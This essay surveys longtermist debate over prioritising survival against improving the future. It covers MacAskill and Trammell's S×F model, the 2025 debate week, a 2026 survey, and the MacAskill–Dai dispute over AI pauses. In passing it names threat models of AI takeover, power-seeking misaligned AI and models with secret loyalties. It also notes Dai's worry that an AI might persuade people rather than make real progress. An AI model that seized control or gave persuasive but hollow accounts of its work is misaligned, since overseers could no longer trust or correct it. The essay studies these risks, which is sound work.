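Some longtermists worry that successful work could do harm. One participant noted that many visions of the future that seemed fine a century ago would look bad today, whereas most moral views recommend preventing extinction. Another pointed out that if utilitarians gained control of 5% more of the universe, everyone else would lose 5%. These are good reasons to keep options open rather than promote one vision. MacAskill largely agrees, and wants society to reach "viatopia," his term for a state from which it can find its own way to a near-best future. Reducing the risk of a permanent dictatorship would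 help without requiring anyone to know what the best future is.

### What kind of world needs saving?

The calculations so far treat S and F as separate, but a world that nearly destroys itself is probably badly run in other ways too. MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with two equally likely possibilities:

| State of the world | Risk of a near-total loss | F |
|---|---|---|
| Well run | 2% | 19% |
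| Badly run | 38% | 1% |
| Average | 20% | 10% |

Suppose a safety project prevents a catastrophe. Such catastrophes are 19 times as common in the badly run world, so there is a 95% chance that the project saved the badly run world. The expected value of the saved future is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. Saving the world is then worth only about a fifth as much as the 10% average suggested.

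The result depends on whether the project cuts risk by the same proportion or by the same amount in both worlds. Cutting it by a tenth removes 3.8 percentage points in the badly run world and only 0.2 in the well-run one, so the fivefold reduction applies. Cutting it by one percentage point saves each world equally often, so the average saved future is worth the full 10%.

MacAskill and Trammell also consider a reason why worlds that need saving might be better than average. If a given amount of computing power can produce far more intelligence than people now expect, AI could become dangerous more suddenly, but a civilisation that survived could also create more value with its computers. They think this effect is probably weaker, though they accept that this is debatable.

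### When one project changes both

A project can also change both S and F. When S is 80% and F is 10%, raising S by one point adds 0.1 points to the expected value, as does raising F by 0.125 points. A safety measure that raises S by one point therefore does twice as much good if it also raises F by 0.125 points, and it does harm if it lowers F by more than about that amount.

Suppose a government reduces the risk of takeover by placing all advanced AI in one secure laboratory. If S rises from 80% to 81% but the greater risk of dictatorship lowers F from 10% to 9.8%, the expected value falls from 8% to 7.94%. Someone who counted only the lives saved from takeover would still consider the laboratory a success.

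Small side effects on F matter this much only because F is low and S is high. If both were 50%, lowering F by 0.2 points would cancel only a fifth of the benefit of raising S by one point.

### What counts as surviving?

MacAskill and Trammell's model counts an AI takeover that leads to a worthless future as a failure of Surviving, even if intelligent machines spread across the galaxy. In the 2025 debate, preventing an AI takeover mostly counted as improving the future instead, because the organiser, Toby Tremlett, used a definition close to total extinction in *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week*.

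| What happens | Does it count against S in the model? | Did it count as extinction in the debate? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI with worthless goals takes over and keeps humans alive | Yes | No |
| An AI with no feelings and worthless goals kills every human | Yes | No, as the question was worded, though the organiser later said it should |
| Conscious AI systems kill every human and then live good lives | No, if their civilisation is worth more than 0.1% of the best future | No |
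| A dictator permanently limits the future to 5% of its potential | No | No |

Where we draw the boundary of Flourishing can decide the ranking by itself. If Flourishing includes preventing an AI takeover that would lead to a worthless future, then it also includes much of today's alignment work and no longer looks neglected.

MacAskill and Trammell noticed that aliens create a similar problem for their own model. An unfeeling AI with worthless goals might occupy galaxies that aliens would otherwise have used well, which would make its effect on the universe negative rather than close to zero. Under their definitions, such a takeover would no longer count against S. They didn't want reclassifying takeovers to settle the argument, so for this comparison they set zero at the value of a takeover by such an AI.

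Aliens could also lower F. Suppose a human future would achieve 10% of its potential, but aliens would use half of the same region equally well if humans didn't exist. If the two civilisations met and split the disputed half evenly, humanity would displace aliens from a quarter of the region. That would subtract 2.5 points from both the 10 that humans achieve and the 100 of the best future, so F would fall to 7.5/97.5, or about 7.7%.

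### What do longtermists choose?

The debate ran from March 17 to 23, 2025. Tremlett asked forum users whether the next talented person or funder would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction than by increasing the value of futures in which we survive. Users voted on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and many explained their votes in the *Discussion Thread*.

Many of those who favoured preventing extinction said improving the future was less tractable. One thought increasing the value of good futures was probably more important, but still voted for preventing extinction because it seemed more tractable. Among those who favoured improving the future, some thought Flourishing was more neglected, while others cared most about preventing extreme suffering.

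The votes are hard to interpret because voters understood the statement differently. One ignored the definition of extinction because it was so far from ordinary usage, and agreed fairly strongly. Another thought that AI risk deserved the most attention but disagreed with the statement, since an AI that killed everyone would still be intelligent life. Two people who both wanted to prevent a takeover could therefore vote in opposite directions. The voters also weren't a representative sample of longtermists, since anyone who used the forum could take part.

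Michelle Hutchinson has the impression that longtermists have shifted their focus over the past few years from extinction to dangers such as extreme power concentration. She gives several reasons. AI systems understand human intentions better than many people expected, and more researchers now work on alignment. AI is also improving slowly enough for someone to plan to seize control of it, but perhaps too quickly for governments to prepare. She also thinks the US government respects the separation of powers less than longtermists had expected at this stage.

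Hutchinson worries that some of the shift has worse causes. Longtermists may be following the general mood, or emphasising power concentration because their allies find it more plausible than extinction. She now gives higher priority to the dangers that don't threaten extinction, but she still isn't sure they are as important as the ones that do.

MacAskill replied to her post with some slightly more systematic evidence. He had surveyed people at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026 and asked them where they would send a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. Their combined ranking was:

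1. AI-enabled concentration of human power
2. Misaligned AI that seeks power
3. AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making, tied with governance after AGI
5. Biological risks
6. The character of AI systems
7. The wellbeing and rights of AI systems
8. Acausal trade
9. Space governance

Only 16 people completed the survey, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to answer were probably not typical. If a couple of them had answered differently, the first two places might have been reversed. The ranking also doesn't show how large the gaps between places were.

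The question was only about what one additional person should work on. MacAskill estimates that longtermists and AI safety groups put 10 to 100 times more money and labour into AI safety than into preventing AI-enabled power concentration. Someone could therefore want most people to work on alignment but the next person to work on preventing coups.

### How often does the choice matter?

Some longtermists think these distinctions rarely affect what anyone should do. One participant in the debate partly rejected the question because much of the work affects both the chance of survival and the quality of the future. Another compared an AI takeover to a serious car crash, which is worth avoiding because it might kill you and because it could make your life much worse if you survived.

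Hutchinson agrees that many measures help with several dangers. For instance, if employees at AI companies can safely report wrongdoing, they might reveal that a model is dangerously misaligned or that an executive secretly plans to control it. A participant in the debate gave the example of promoting democracy, which could reduce both extinction risk and the risk of a bad future. Work on AI systems' values could help too. MacAskill and Trammell hope to find values that would lead to a good future even if the AI took over, and help people make wise decisions if it didn't.

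As these examples show, the choice matters less for someone who wants to improve whistleblower laws. But a biologist who could develop either pandemic defences or tests for AI consciousness still has to choose, and so does the foundation that would pay for the work. Hutchinson also sees a conflict within AI safety, because reducing the risk of misaligned AI can require different work from reducing the risk of people misusing AI.

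MacAskill and Trammell recommend a mix of work on Surviving and Flourishing. Because the model multiplies the two, the best project overall is unlikely to be the one that raises either S or F the most. They expect personal fit to decide many career choices. Someone excellent at laboratory work might do far more good in biosecurity than in an unfamiliar field that the model ranks twice as high. They think work on Flourishing suits people who are comfortable with unsettled questions and can move between abstract ethics and practical projects. Many others may prepare best by building skills or savings until the field has more opportunities.

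### Is a long pause worth more than several short ones?

Extra time would help with the widest range of problems, because researchers could use it to work on alignment while governments prepared to prevent coups and philosophers studied digital minds. MacAskill and Wei Dai both favour slowing AI development at some stage, but they disagree about how the benefits grow as a pause gets longer.

MacAskill thinks each doubling of the time available is worth at most as much as the one before. He is mainly concerned with an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software. On his view, extending it from six months to a year would do at least as much good as extending it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier to achieve. He adds that short delays might be especially useful because they would stop people from being taken completely by surprise and could give society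 enough time to reach a state from which it can solve the remaining problems.

Dai thinks a pause may need to last for decades, partly because a good outcome requires solving several problems at once. He gives two other reasons why later years could be worth more than earlier ones:

- **More capable researchers.** People might find ways to enhance human intelligence during the pause, and each new generation could then solve the problems faster.
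- **A threshold for good decisions.** Humanity might need to understand the dangers well enough to choose the right policy. The last year of work before that point could be worth more than all the earlier ones.

The next table compares the two views using the illustrative curve from Dai's example of four problems that must all be solved.

| Extension of the pause | Benefit if every doubling is worth the same | Increase in the chance of solving one problem | Increase in the chance of solving all four |
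|---|---|---|---|
| From six months to one year | One unit | 1.6 points | 1.0 points |
| From ten years to twenty years | One unit | 12.5 points | 27.0 points |

Dai's curve favours the longer extension even when there is only one problem. Each added year then achieves less than the last, but the longer extension adds twenty times as many years, so it can still do more good overall. MacAskill's assumption is therefore much stronger than ordinary diminishing returns. It requires each year of the second decade to be worth only a twentieth as much as an early year.

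That might be true if researchers find most of the easy improvements quickly, or if AI helps them finish within months. Dai doubts it because protecting digital minds may require understanding consciousness, and defending people against manipulation may require an account of good philosophical reasoning, which could take decades. Dai also fears that AI may by its nature favour concentrated power so strongly that no good solution exists.

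MacAskill replies that people should ask how much good they can do, not only whether they can solve a problem completely. He also sees useful work that doesn't depend on a pause, such as checking AI models for secret loyalties and training AI to work on these problems sooner. Dai worries that persuading people might be easier for such an AI than making real progress.

Neither side has evidence about pauses of this length. The halts that AI companies announced in 2026 lasted from days to a few months and covered only some of the companies' work. On either view a year-long pause would be worth having, so the disagreement makes little difference to someone trying to extend a six-week delay.

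It matters more to people deciding what to build in the meantime. Dai fears that a new movement devoted to Flourishing would become overconfident in its own solutions, and that its members' jobs and reputations would depend on them. If members told governments that the problems were under control, they could make a long pause harder. MacAskill answers that hardly anyone works on these problems now, and that a small, imperfect movement would be better than none.
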